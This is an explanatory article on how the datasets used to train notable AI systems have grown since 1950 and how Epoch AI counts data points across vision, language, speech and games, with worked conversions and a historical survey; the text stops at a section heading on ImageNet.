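# Growth in the data used to train notable AI systems, and whether data limits further scaling

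## What training data is and where the figures come from

Training data is the set of examples an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, such as photographs for a system that recognises objects, text for a system that writes, or rounds of play for a system that plays a game. Researchers count it in data points, and a system's dataset size is the number of distinct data points used to train it. The research group Epoch AI records these sizes, and the statistics website Our World in Data charts them. Since 1950, the largest datasets used to train notable AI systems have grown from 40 data points to tens of trillions.

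Theseus, a robotic mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950, had 40 training data points. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), it learned its way through a maze by bumping into walls, and each wall counts as one data point. At the other end of the range, a table in *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual text for training, lists 36 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) for Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The second number is nearly a trillion times the first, but the ratio shows little beyond the difference in scale because a maze wall and a piece of text are different things. Counts can be compared only within one domain, meaning one kind of task such as vision, language or games.

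Developers can buy more computing power to train larger models, but the stock of human-written text grows slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3 percent a year, while the computation used in the main stage of training quadruples each year. If both rates hold, developers will eventually have more computing power than they can use on new human text.

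### How a model learns from examples

The core of an AI system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current systems use neural networks, which are models made of layers of simple processing units. Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between these units. Theseus had 40 parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, which take up about 700 gigabytes of disk space.

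An algorithm sets these numbers, the model's weights, during training. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the model processes examples, and when it makes mistakes, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Over very many adjustments, the network comes to represent patterns in the data. In an image model, the first layers may detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

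A language model can learn from text without the labels that people usually have to supply for photographs, because the text itself contains the right answers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. At each point in the text, the model receives the preceding tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the token counts in the trillions refer to it. Later stages refine the model for particular uses.

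Our World in Data's rule of thumb is that three English words make about four tokens, or 0.75 words per token. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) use 0.8 words per token in *Will we run out of data?*. The exact ratio depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) measures text in bytes instead. Villalobos and colleagues found that common tokenizers yield between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte. This spread hardly matters when two datasets differ in size by a factor of a thousand, but it can matter a good deal when they differ by a factor of two.

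Loss is the measure of how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed:

loss = −ln(p)

If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, its loss on that token is 0.69, and if it is certain of the correct token, its loss is zero. Researchers average the loss over many tokens of text kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it. This average is also called log-perplexity. One of the small models in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached a loss of 3.347 after training on 100 million distinct tokens. Raising e to that power gives about 28, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

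Developers may run a model through the same data more than once. One run through the whole dataset is a pass (the usual word in the literature is "epoch"). Passes do not change the dataset size. The example in Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) is a person learning to identify birds from 100 different photographs: the training data size is 100, however often the learner goes back over them. What passes do change is the amount of material that the model processes, as Xu and colleagues write it out:

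tokens processed = distinct tokens × passes

Dataset size is easy to confuse with total training tokens. The figure of 36 trillion for Qwen3, for instance, comes from a column of total training tokens, and it equals the dataset size only if the developers made a single pass through the data.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). For language models Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a widely used approximation:

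training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × distinct tokens × passes

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Producing a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Epoch AI's *Records* uses Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, as its worked example. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on a single pass over 2 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI also calculated the figure from the hardware, multiplying 1,720,320 hours of processor time by the processor's rated speed and an assumed 40 percent utilisation, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results are within about a tenth of each other, which is close for estimates of this sort. Data and compute tend to rise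 together because, under the formula, training a model of fixed size on twice the data in a single pass takes twice the compute. If a developer's compute grows but its data does not, it has to use the extra compute on a larger model or more passes.

### Growth on a logarithmic axis

A range from 40 to 36 trillion is too wide to read on an ordinary vertical axis. GPT-2, a leading language model of 2019, had an estimated 4 billion tokens of training data. On an axis one metre tall with 36 trillion at the top, GPT-2 would sit a tenth of a millimetre above zero, and Theseus about a trillionth of a metre. Our World in Data therefore uses a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1 trillion to 10 trillion. Each factor of 10 is one order of magnitude (OOM), and the range from Theseus to Qwen3 spans about 12 of them.

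Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this axis. Growth is exponential when a quantity is multiplied by the same number every year; call that number the growth factor, g. A dataset size that starts at D₀ then reaches, after t years,

D(t) = D₀ × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log₁₀ D(t) = log₁₀ D₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The height on the chart is log₁₀ D(t), which rises by a constant log₁₀ g each year. The chart therefore shows a straight line whose slope is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. A steeper line means a larger growth factor, and an upward bend means the growth factor has increased.

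Researchers state growth rates in three ways, and two formulas connect them:

growth factor = 10^(OOM a year)

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

The second formula comes from solving gᵗ = 2 for t and converting years to months. With a growth factor of 2, the two logarithms cancel and the doubling time is 12 months, as it should be. Some other values:

| Growth factor | OOM a year | Doubling time |
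|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 0.013 | 281 months (over 23 years) |
| 2 | 0.30 | 12 months |
| 2.4 | 0.38 | 9.5 months |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7.6 months |
| 4 | 0.60 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 months |

Pretraining compute doubles every six months and web text doubles in a little over 23 years, based on figures from Kim and colleagues. The figure for text is uncertain because Villalobos and colleagues, whose work it draws on, found conflicting evidence about the growth of the web and settled on a range of 0 to 10 percent a year. Even at 10 percent, text would take about seven years to double.

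Annual growth factors that look similar lead to very different dataset sizes within a decade. A dataset that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 1,000 in ten years, while one that triples every year grows by a factor of about 59,000.

### Epoch AI's database

The figures for individual systems come from Epoch AI's public database, which covered over 3,700 models by November 2026, the earliest from 1950. The database began as the dataset for a 2022 paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Staff have since extended it using literature reviews, histories of the field, conference proceedings and outside suggestions, and an automated search now looks for new releases every week.

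To be included in the database, a system must be reliably documented, have a component that learns, and have been trained. The last condition excludes purely theoretical work, such as Marvin Minsky's thesis on learning machines, which reports no trained model. The database does include Minsky's SNARC, a learning machine from the early 1950s.

Most entries are not notable systems. Of 3,731 records, 1,128 (30 percent) meet a criterion for notability, and the charts of notable systems draw on those alone. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, one of the following is enough:

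- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally on a recognised benchmark (a standard test);
- historical significance;
- equivalent notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

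Once any model has cost more than $100 million, the cost threshold becomes 1 percent of the most expensive model's cost, because that exceeds the fixed $1 million. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the threshold is probably now several million.

High training cost was a later addition to the criteria for inclusion. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, last edited in February 2024, lists only four: an improvement on the state of the art, citations, historical relevance and significant use. It sets the citation threshold at 1,000, a figure that Epoch AI's main database page still repeats in one place. High training cost then appears as a criterion in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, an undated page from when the list held just over 800 models.

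These changes affect any trend line. Training cost rises with compute, and compute rises with data, so a rule that admits expensive models will tend to admit models with large datasets. It also admits them immediately, whereas a new model needs years to collect 5,000 citations. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI prefers the version that used the most compute. Each of these choices is reasonable for following the most important systems, but the resulting selection of prominent and expensive models does not represent AI development in general.

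Coverage is also uneven over time. In June 2026 the database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from later years. Epoch AI calls the early coverage quite sparse. It took those entries from textbooks and reviews and did not search systematically. Coverage is best for language and vision models from 2018 onward.

Many developers do not publish the details of their training runs, so Epoch AI estimates what it can. It gives each record an accuracy label, defined as a 90 percent confidence interval. A "confident" record should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one to within a factor of about 31. Even a factor of 31 is small on an axis that covers 12 orders of magnitude, so errors of this size would not obscure the seven-decade rise. They could distort a comparison between two recent systems, because for a quantity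 that doubles every year, a factor of 3 corresponds to 19 months of growth and a factor of 31 to about five years. The label follows the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), usually compute, so a dataset size can be better known than its label suggests.

### The Our World in Data chart

Our World in Data processes Epoch AI's records and plots each notable system by its publication date. It long kept separate charts for training data, parameters and compute, and the training data chart was still online on 19 August 2026. By late November it had combined all three into one page, *Notable AI models*, where the reader chooses which quantity to plot. The old charts' addresses now open that page, which uses data downloaded on 26 November 2026.

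Published descriptions of the chart therefore refer to different versions of it. For example, the trend line in *Scaling up* runs from 2010 to October 2024, and Epoch AI has since added two more years of systems. Older points can also move, because Epoch AI revises its speculative estimates as more information about a system becomes available.

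## What counts as one data point in vision, language, speech and games

Each system on the training data chart has a single number for its dataset size, but the unit depends on the task. *Measuring dataset size in Machine Learning*, a working document by Epoch AI's staff, sets out the units and ways to convert the figures that developers publish. The staff wanted numbers they could obtain easily, and aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

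### Four ways to measure a dataset

The most literal measure is the number of bytes the data takes up before compression. Bytes can measure any kind of data, but counting them puts too much weight on repetition. A 4K image has four times as many pixels as a full-HD image of the same scene, but neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so a model will not learn four times as much from it. The problem is greater for video, since each frame nearly repeats the one before.

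Compression removes much of this repetition, but the compressed size depends on the method and its settings. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of 16 hours of speech per gigabyte of MP3 audio. Saving the same recordings at twice the bit rate would double the number of bytes but leave the amount of speech unchanged.

Information theory offers measures that do not depend on file format. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and no general procedure can compute it. A file of random digits also has high Kolmogorov complexity, because no short program produces it, even though it contains nothing to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) addresses this second problem by separating entropy, the random and unpredictable part of the information, from "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.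 The paper includes procedures for measuring epiplexity and uses it to explain why pretraining on text transfers to other tasks more broadly than pretraining on images.

Epiplexity is closer than a byte count to what readers of the chart want to know, but it depends on the observer and does not measure whether the structure it captures is useful for a particular task. Measuring it also requires the data itself, but a historical database has to rely on published descriptions.

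The remaining option is to pick a unit for each kind of data, such as an image or a word, and count the units. Epoch AI chose this method because papers often report the count or a number easily converted to it. The drawback is that a 16 × 16 pixel thumbnail and a 4K photograph each count as one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, also defines dataset size as the number of records, and warns that this count doesn't reflect how much storage the records need or how informative they are.

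Epoch AI's units are as follows:

| Task | One data point |
|---|---|
| Classification in general, including text | a training example |
| Image classification | an image |
| Image captioning | an image paired with one caption |
| Text generation | a word |
| Translation | a sentence pair, or a word in the input language |
| Speech recognition | a spoken word |
| Games and other reinforcement learning | a timestep |

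### Images and captions

Epoch AI regards vision as the simplest domain, because researchers start from a fixed collection and the image is the natural unit. Epoch AI counts only the images that the model trains on. The widely used 2012 version of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has 1.28 million training images and another 50,000 for checking results, so Epoch AI records 1.28 million.

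Altered copies do not count either. Developers often rotate, resize or shift images to add variety to the training data, which is called data augmentation. Epoch AI ignores the extra copies because they add little to the cost of acquiring the data, and that cost is part of what it wants to track.

A captioning system learns to describe pictures, and each picture may have several descriptions. Epoch AI counts every image-caption pair. Its example is Show and Tell, a captioning system from 2015, whose developers used a dataset called MSCOCO with 82,783 training images and five sentences for each:

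82,783 × 5 = 413,915 data points

Five captions for one photograph therefore count as much as five photographs with one caption each, although the five captions probably overlap a lot. Caption length doesn't affect the count either. The same developers also trained a version of the system on a larger dataset, SBU, which has a million photographs with the descriptions their owners uploaded. Many of those descriptions mention nothing visible in the picture. Epoch AI's example uses the smaller, cleaner dataset, so the recorded size reflects a judgement about quality.

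### Text and translation

For text, a data point is one occurrence of a word. The chart counts distinct data points, and each occurrence counts as distinct even when the word repeats, so if "the" occurs a million times in a dataset, it contributes a million data points.

Epoch AI chose to count words rather than tokens because the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. The problem is worse for older systems, many of which used N-grams (groups of N consecutive words), because a researcher could count each group as a token. Some tokenizers also replace every word outside a fixed vocabulary with the same "unknown" marker, which reflects the tokenizer more than the text.

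Modern developers usually report tokens or file sizes, so Epoch AI has to convert them. OpenAI lists five sources of text for GPT-3, with 410, 19, 12, 55 and 3 billion tokens, for a total of 499 billion. At 0.75 words per token, that gives:

499 billion tokens × 0.75 = 374 billion words

For a file size, the calculation starts from the length of a word. An English letter takes one byte in the usual text encoding, UTF-8, and an average word has about five letters. A gigabyte, or a billion bytes, then holds about 200 million words. OpenAI gave the size of GPT-2's training text as 40 gigabytes:

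40 GB × 200 million words per GB = 8 billion words

This estimate leaves out the spaces. Counting one space after each word brings a word to six bytes and lowers the total to 6.7 billion words, a small difference for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Another published estimate for GPT-2, 4 billion tokens, is harder to reconcile with the file size. At 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, 40 gigabytes should yield between 8 and 20 billion tokens. Epoch AI's 8 billion words correspond to about 10.7 billion tokens, which is within that range.

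The conversions are less certain outside English. Mandarin, Japanese and Korean characters take three bytes each. Epoch AI assumes two characters per word for Mandarin and three for the other two languages, which gives 167 million and 111 million words per gigabyte. Its staff based these word lengths on character counts from the first few sentences of popular Wikipedia articles. They also had to decide what counts as a word, because Mandarin and Japanese do not put spaces between words. Epoch AI follows the dictionary, so it counts the Japanese for "studied", which has six characters, as one word. It says such choices could change a dataset's size several times over.

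In August 2026, Our World in Data's notes on the chart gave the unit for language as words in one place and tokens in another. In English, a token count is a third higher than a word count, so Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be 27 trillion words. The difference is too small to see on the full chart, but mixing units can affect estimates of recent growth. Epoch AI also revised its guidance on dataset sizes in June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, so older and newer records may follow different versions of the rules.

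Our World in Data describes Epoch AI's usual unit as the smallest one that triggers an update of the model. This description is useful but not literally true of language models, which process many tokens before each update (4 million for Llama 2, according to Epoch AI). It may be better to define the unit as the smallest piece of data on which the model makes a prediction and is scored on it. Even this definition does not fit every case, since a captioning system predicts a caption word by word, but Epoch AI counts the whole caption as one data point.

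The same document gives two units for translation data. Its summary table uses words in the input language, as does Epoch AI's 2024 database guide, while its detailed sections use sentence pairs. The argument for pairs is that a translation system learns from a sentence together with its translation, and researchers report their data that way. As with captions, counting pairs ignores their length.

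The choice of unit matters for one of Epoch AI's own examples, an early neural translation system from 2014. Its developers selected 348 million words from an English-French collection of 850 million. Epoch AI records 36 million sentence pairs, so the count in words is nearly ten times the count in pairs. That figure is probably too high, because it covers the whole collection. If the selected sentences were of average length, the system learned from about 15 million pairs.

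### Speech and the Deep Speech 2 error

Developers usually report speech data in hours. For speech recognition, Epoch AI converts the hours to words for consistency with text, though it noted that treating spoken and written words as equal could mislead because a spoken word carries more information. It left open how to count data for systems that generate speech, where qualities such as pitch matter more.

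The conversion relies on a study of how fast people read aloud. The rate is 228 words a minute (13,680 an hour) for English and 158 words a minute (9,480 an hour) for Mandarin.

Epoch AI's main example is Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. According to *Deep Speech 2* (2015), its English training data consisted of 11,940 hours of labelled speech in 8 million utterances. The rule gives:

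11,940 hours × 13,680 words an hour = 163 million words

Epoch AI's document multiplies the hours by 820,800 instead of 13,680 and arrives at 9.8 billion words, 60 times too many. The error comes from multiplying 228 words per minute by the 3,600 seconds in an hour rather than by the 60 minutes.

The larger figure of 9.8 billion words cannot be right, because the recordings are too short to contain that many. An average utterance in the English data lasts 5.4 seconds and would have to hold 1,225 words. Baidu's paper also reports an average of 14.1 characters a second, which comes to about 606 million characters in total, far fewer than 9.8 billion words would need.

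Given the character count, even 163 million is probably somewhat high, as it would leave only 3.7 characters per word. At five characters per word, the total would be 121 million. Epoch AI mentions another estimate of American speaking speed, 150 words a minute, which gives 107 million. These estimates are all within a factor of two of each other, a difference that would hardly show on the chart. An error of a factor of 60 would be visible, and it is larger than the factor of 31 that Epoch AI allows for its least certain records. The mistake is in a worked example and may never have reached the database, but any speech record that used the same multiplier would be too large by the same factor.

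The document also contains a smaller error in its conversion from file size to words. Its figure for 30 gigabytes of English speech is 18 million words, but at 16 hours per gigabyte, that much speech lasts 480 hours and contains about 6.6 million words at Epoch AI's rate.

### Games and timesteps

Game-playing systems usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the system that acts) tries actions and receives rewards. The agent produces its own data as it plays, so there is no fixed dataset. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent to play Atari 2600 video games from the images on the screen. They point out that what the agent has learned determines what it sees next. If it currently rates moving left as the best action, most new examples will come from the left side of the screen until it rates another action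 higher.

The agent stored past experience in a replay memory, but this held only the million most recent frames and continually overwrote the oldest. At any moment, it held a small part of what the agent had learned from.

Epoch AI considered four units for such systems. An episode is a complete run, such as one full game, and a trajectory is a sequence of observations and actions that the agent trains on. A timestep is a single cycle of observing and acting. The fourth unit, information gain, measures how far a piece of experience lets the agent move from its current strategy towards the best one.

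Information gain comes closest to what matters for learning. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a long attempt can teach the agent much more than one that fails at once. But calculating information gain requires knowing the full range of situations that can arise in the game, which published papers hardly ever report. Episodes are easier to count, but they vary in length, and some environments never end. Trajectories suit only some training methods.

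Timesteps occur in nearly all reinforcement learning experiments and are much easier to find in papers. More timesteps also generally mean a higher cost, because an agent usually generates its data by running the game, which takes computing. The link is weaker when people judge the agent's behaviour, since their time can become a large part of the cost. Epoch AI describes its choice as subjective and allows exceptions for particular systems.

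Mnih and colleagues trained their agent on 10 million frames, which Epoch AI records as 10 million timesteps. The two units can differ, because the Atari agent looked at the screen and chose an action only on every fourth frame (every third in Space Invaders), repeating the action in between. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives 30 minutes of Atari play as 108,000 frames but only 27,000 timesteps. If the 10 million includes the skipped frames, the agent had about 2.5 million timesteps. Epoch AI discusses a different complication, that the network receives the last four frames together as one input, but ignores it for simplicity.

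The count also leaves out how much use the agent makes of each timestep. In the published algorithm, the agent draws 32 stored experiences at random after every step and learns from them. If the memory holds a million experiences, each one has a 1 in a million chance on every draw, and it stays in the memory for a million steps:

32 draws × 1,000,000 steps × 1/1,000,000 = 32 uses on average

This is roughly like making 32 passes over a fixed dataset. Some other methods discard each experience after a single update, so two agents with the same number of timesteps may have received very different amounts of training.

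### Why counts from different domains cannot be compared

GPT-2 has the most data points, followed by the Atari agent and then ImageNet, but the order reverses when the data is measured in uncompressed bytes, because a data point is a different unit in each case.

| Training data | Data points | Uncompressed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 billion words | 40 GB |
| Atari agent | 10 million frames | 71 GB |
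| ImageNet | 1.28 million images | 193 GB |

The GPT-2 figure is the text size that OpenAI reported. For the Atari agent, Mnih and colleagues shrank each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels. At one byte per pixel, a frame takes 7,056 bytes and ten million frames take 71 gigabytes. The original ImageNet photographs vary in size, so the ImageNet figure assumes 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for image networks. At three bytes of colour per pixel, an image takes 150,528 bytes and the collection takes 193 gigabytes.

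GPT-2's training set therefore has 6,250 times as many data points as ImageNet but about a fifth as many bytes. Language models sit far above image classifiers on the chart largely because text is counted in small units.

Measuring in bytes would not settle the ranking, because the Atari agent can have the most data of the three or the least, depending on where in the process its data is measured. The original Atari frames are 210 × 160 pixels in colour. At three bytes per pixel, 10 million of them take 1,008 gigabytes, five times as much as ImageNet. If the agent saw only every fourth frame, the shrunken frames it saw take 18 gigabytes, less than GPT-2's text.

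Counts of data points depend just as much on the unit. GPT-2's training text came from about 8 million documents, so GPT-2 would have ranked below the Atari agent if Epoch AI had used the document as the unit for language. Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) note in *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* that comparing the sizes of two datasets is not straightforward, especially when they hold different kinds of data.

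### What a comparison within one domain can hide

Datasets in the same domain share a common unit, but one image or word may still hold much more than another. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 grey pixels. ImageNet has 21 times as many images, and at the sizes assumed above, each takes up 192 times as many bytes, so the whole dataset is about 4,100 times as large.

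In speech, the choice of unit can reverse a ranking even within one project. Baidu trained Deep Speech 2 separately on English and on Mandarin:

| Unit | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 11,940 | 9,400 |
| Words, at Epoch AI's rates | 163 million | 89 million |
| Characters, at the reported rates | 606 million | 112 million |
| Utterances | 8 million | 11 million |

The English dataset is larger by hours, words and characters, but the Mandarin dataset has more utterances. The ratio of English to Mandarin ranges from 1.3 in hours to 5.4 in characters, mainly because a Chinese character represents more speech than an English letter. The choice of tokenizer can have a similar effect on text. With tokenizers producing between 0.2 and 0.5 tokens per byte, two developers could report token counts that differ by a factor of 2.5 for the same file.

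Duplicates add to the uncertainty because web collections contain many copies of the same material, and any copies the developer does not remove increase the reported size without adding anything new to learn from. OpenAI removed duplicates from GPT-2's text before reporting its size. Games raise a related problem because successive frames are very similar, yet each counts as a separate data point.

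A count of data points also does not measure their quality. Emam and colleagues describe JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images in which about 20 percent of the labels are wrong. The collection is also very uneven, with 2 million pictures of flowers but fewer than 100 pictures in each of more than 3,000 categories. They also report an experiment with 3.5 billion Instagram images, in which a model trained only on images whose labels matched the categories in the final test did better than one trained on the full collection. The experiment shows that relevance can matter more than size for a particular task. It does not show that smaller datasets are better in general, because the advantage depends on knowing the test categories in advance.

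Variety may matter as well. When Baidu's researchers trained on random samples of their English recordings, the error rate fell by about 40 percent for each tenfold increase in hours. They suspected that adding new speakers, microphones and background noises was as important as adding hours, but they lacked the labels to check. They also mixed noise into 40 percent of the utterances and said this increased the "effective size" of the data. Under Epoch AI's rule on augmentation, the added noise leaves the dataset size unchanged.

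Additional measurements could fill some of these gaps. *Measuring Data* (2022) proposes that developers document properties such as average sentence length and image size, which software can calculate quickly and which make datasets easier to compare. A historical database could use these figures only if developers published them.

### Systems that learn from both images and text

The rules treat each system as having one main kind of data, although a growing number of systems learn from images and text together. Epoch AI's database allows a model to belong to several domains, but its 2024 guide provides only one field for dataset size, so a mixed dataset must be recorded as a single number.

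Adding the usual units together is a poor way to measure a dataset that mixes different kinds of data. If a system learned from a trillion words of text and a billion images, the images would make up 0.1 percent of the data points but 97 percent of the uncompressed bytes, at 224 × 224 pixels per image and five bytes per word. Neither percentage measures how much the images contributed to what the system learned.

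Counting each image-caption pair as one example works if the data contains only such pairs. It stops working once a developer adds plain text, because an article could count either as one example, like a caption, or as hundreds of words.

Another possibility is to count everything in tokens. Some image networks already divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes text. But the number of patches depends on their size. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels but only 49 of 32 × 32. The same 1.28 million ImageNet pictures would count as 251 million data points with the smaller patches and 63 million with the larger ones, compared with 1.28 million under the present rule. Counting patches would also prevent comparison between new systems and the older vision systems on the chart, which Epoch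 AI measures in whole images. Separate totals for words and images would avoid this, but each system would no longer have a single dataset size.

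## 1950 to 2017: from hand-made datasets to data collected from the web

Most early AI researchers made their own training data, a few dozen or a few thousand examples at a time. From the 1990s, researchers found larger supplies on the web, where people had already published text and pictures for other reasons, and in simulators, programs that can produce new examples for as long as the computer runs.

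### Theseus and its 40 data points

Theseus was a wheeled mouse in a maze of five by five squares. A magnet under the floor pulled the mouse, and telephone relays (electrical switches with two positions) controlled the magnet. MIT Technology Review describes a 1952 film in which Shannon explains that the maze's metal walls can be rearranged freely, so the machine has to learn each new layout.

On its first run, the mouse searched by trial and error. When its copper whiskers touched a wall, the magnet backed it away, turned it and moved it in another direction. Each time the mouse left a square, the relays stored the direction it had taken, replacing any earlier one. Once it reached the goal, every square on the successful route held a direction that led one step closer, and on the next run the mouse followed those directions without a mistake. According to Cyberneticzoo's *1952*, a web page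 on the machine, the memory had 50 relays. That is two per square, which gives four possible settings, one for each direction.

Theseus learned in the sense that experience changed its later behavior. But the directions it stored worked for only one maze, and if someone moved a wall, the mouse had to search again. Researchers test later systems on images or sentences that were not in the training data, whereas Theseus learned nothing it could use in a new maze.

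The figure of 40 is uncertain. Our World in Data gives it as the number of walls the mouse bumped into. A five-by-five grid has 40 places for an inner wall, but connecting all 25 squares takes at least 24 openings. That leaves at most 16 inner walls, or 36 walls if the 20 stretches of outer wall are counted. The 40 may therefore be the number of places for an inner wall, or it may come from the circuit that controlled the mouse's movements, which had 40 relays.

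### Roads, digits, backgammon and film ratings

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. He trained it on 1,200 road images drawn by a computer program, because photographing roads in every kind of light and weather would have been slow, and changing the camera's position would have required a new set of photographs. After 40 passes over the images, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre a second.

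MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, followed in 1998 and was 50 times as large. Its makers reused digits that the US standards agency NIST already had, written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. The students' digits were harder to read, so a system trained on one group and tested on the other gave misleading results. To avoid this, MNIST's makers took half of the training images from each group.

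Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained his first neural network for backgammon on the recorded moves of expert players. TD-Gammon, which he introduced in 1992, needed no collected data because it learned by playing against itself. After each move it adjusted its previous estimate of who would win towards its new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. One version played 1.5 million games, or roughly 80 million timesteps at 50 to 60 moves a game. It then lost to a former world champion by a single point over 40 games.

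The data for recommendation systems came from customers. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million ratings that about 480,000 subscribers had given to 17,770 films. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict hidden ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software. A team won in 2009, mainly by blending the predictions of hundreds of models. All the competitors had the same ratings, so the improvement came almost entirely from better methods. Most of the notable recommendation systems of those years used this collection, and dataset sizes barely changed while accuracy rose.

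### More text or better methods

Around 2000, language researchers similarly compared their methods on standard collections of a million words or less, although the web already held hundreds of billions. Banko and Brill (2001) worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, they tested the effect of enlarging the collection while keeping the methods the same.

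Banko and Brill's task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The software hides the word, and the learner picks one using the rest of the sentence. No one had to label the examples by hand, because in well-edited text the right answer is the word the writer used. They gathered a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained four standard learning methods on growing portions of this text, from the first million words to the full billion. They then tested the methods on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, which they had kept out of the training text, and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words.

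Accuracy rose in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic axis and was still rising at a billion words. For "then" and "than", it rose from 96.2 percent at a million words to 98.8 percent at a billion, cutting errors by about two thirds. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent over the same range, cutting errors by nearly half.

In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill compared five learners and found that the worst, given about 20 million words, beat the best given a million. One extremely simple learner chose whichever of the confusable words had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. If it had never seen that pair, it looked at the word before, then at the word after. Trained on 10 million words, it outperformed every other learner trained on a million.

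The same experiment shows that the method still mattered. The counting scheme was among the best learners at a million words and the worst at a billion, so researchers who compared methods on a small collection could choose the wrong one for a large collection. Banko and Brill also sorted the errors that one learner still made after a billion words. In 57 percent of them, a useful clue was present but had not occurred in the training text, so more text might help. In 42 percent, the nearby words that the learner used were not enough to determine the right answer, so more text would not have helped.

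Few tasks come with free labels. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the grammatical tags on a billion words by hand would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million, though they thought better tools could greatly reduce this. They also had ten classifiers, trained on a million words, label new text, and kept only the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent as the text grew to 100 million words, but fell to 95.9 percent at 500 million. They suspected that the selected examples were a biased sample, and that the bias eventually outweighed the benefit of more data.

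A year later, Curran and Osborne argued in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* that some word frequencies do not stabilize even over a billion words. In 1.145 billion words of news, the frequencies of common words such as "the" were stable within the first five million words, but the frequency of "tightness", which occurs 2,652 times, was still changing near the end because such words come in bursts. Shuffling the articles would have reduced this effect by spreading out the bursts, but they kept the original order, which is the order in which real text arrives. They concluded that a large collection needs a model that takes context into account, which is compatible with Banko and Brill's result.

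The best-known argument for relying on data is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google. They contrast physics, where short formulas work well, with language, where even an incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages. They advise researchers to stop looking for an elegant theory and to use simple models with a great deal of data. In their view, speech recognition and translation had advanced furthest because people produce transcripts and translations in the course of ordinary work, so large training sets already existed. They argue from examples and report no controlled experiment of their own. They also don't explain what to do when ordinary work doesn't produce the right data.

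The supply of plain text had grown enormously. The Brown Corpus, a standard research collection of texts from 1961, has about a million words. In 2006 Google published statistics from 1.024 trillion tokens of web text, and in 2007 its researchers built a language model from 2 trillion, according to KubeDojo's *The Accidental Corpus*. Meta used the same number of tokens to train Llama 2 sixteen years later. The 2007 model learned far less from its data because it only counted sequences of up to five words. If a sequence wasn't in the data, the model used the counts for a shorter one.

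### How ImageNet got its labels

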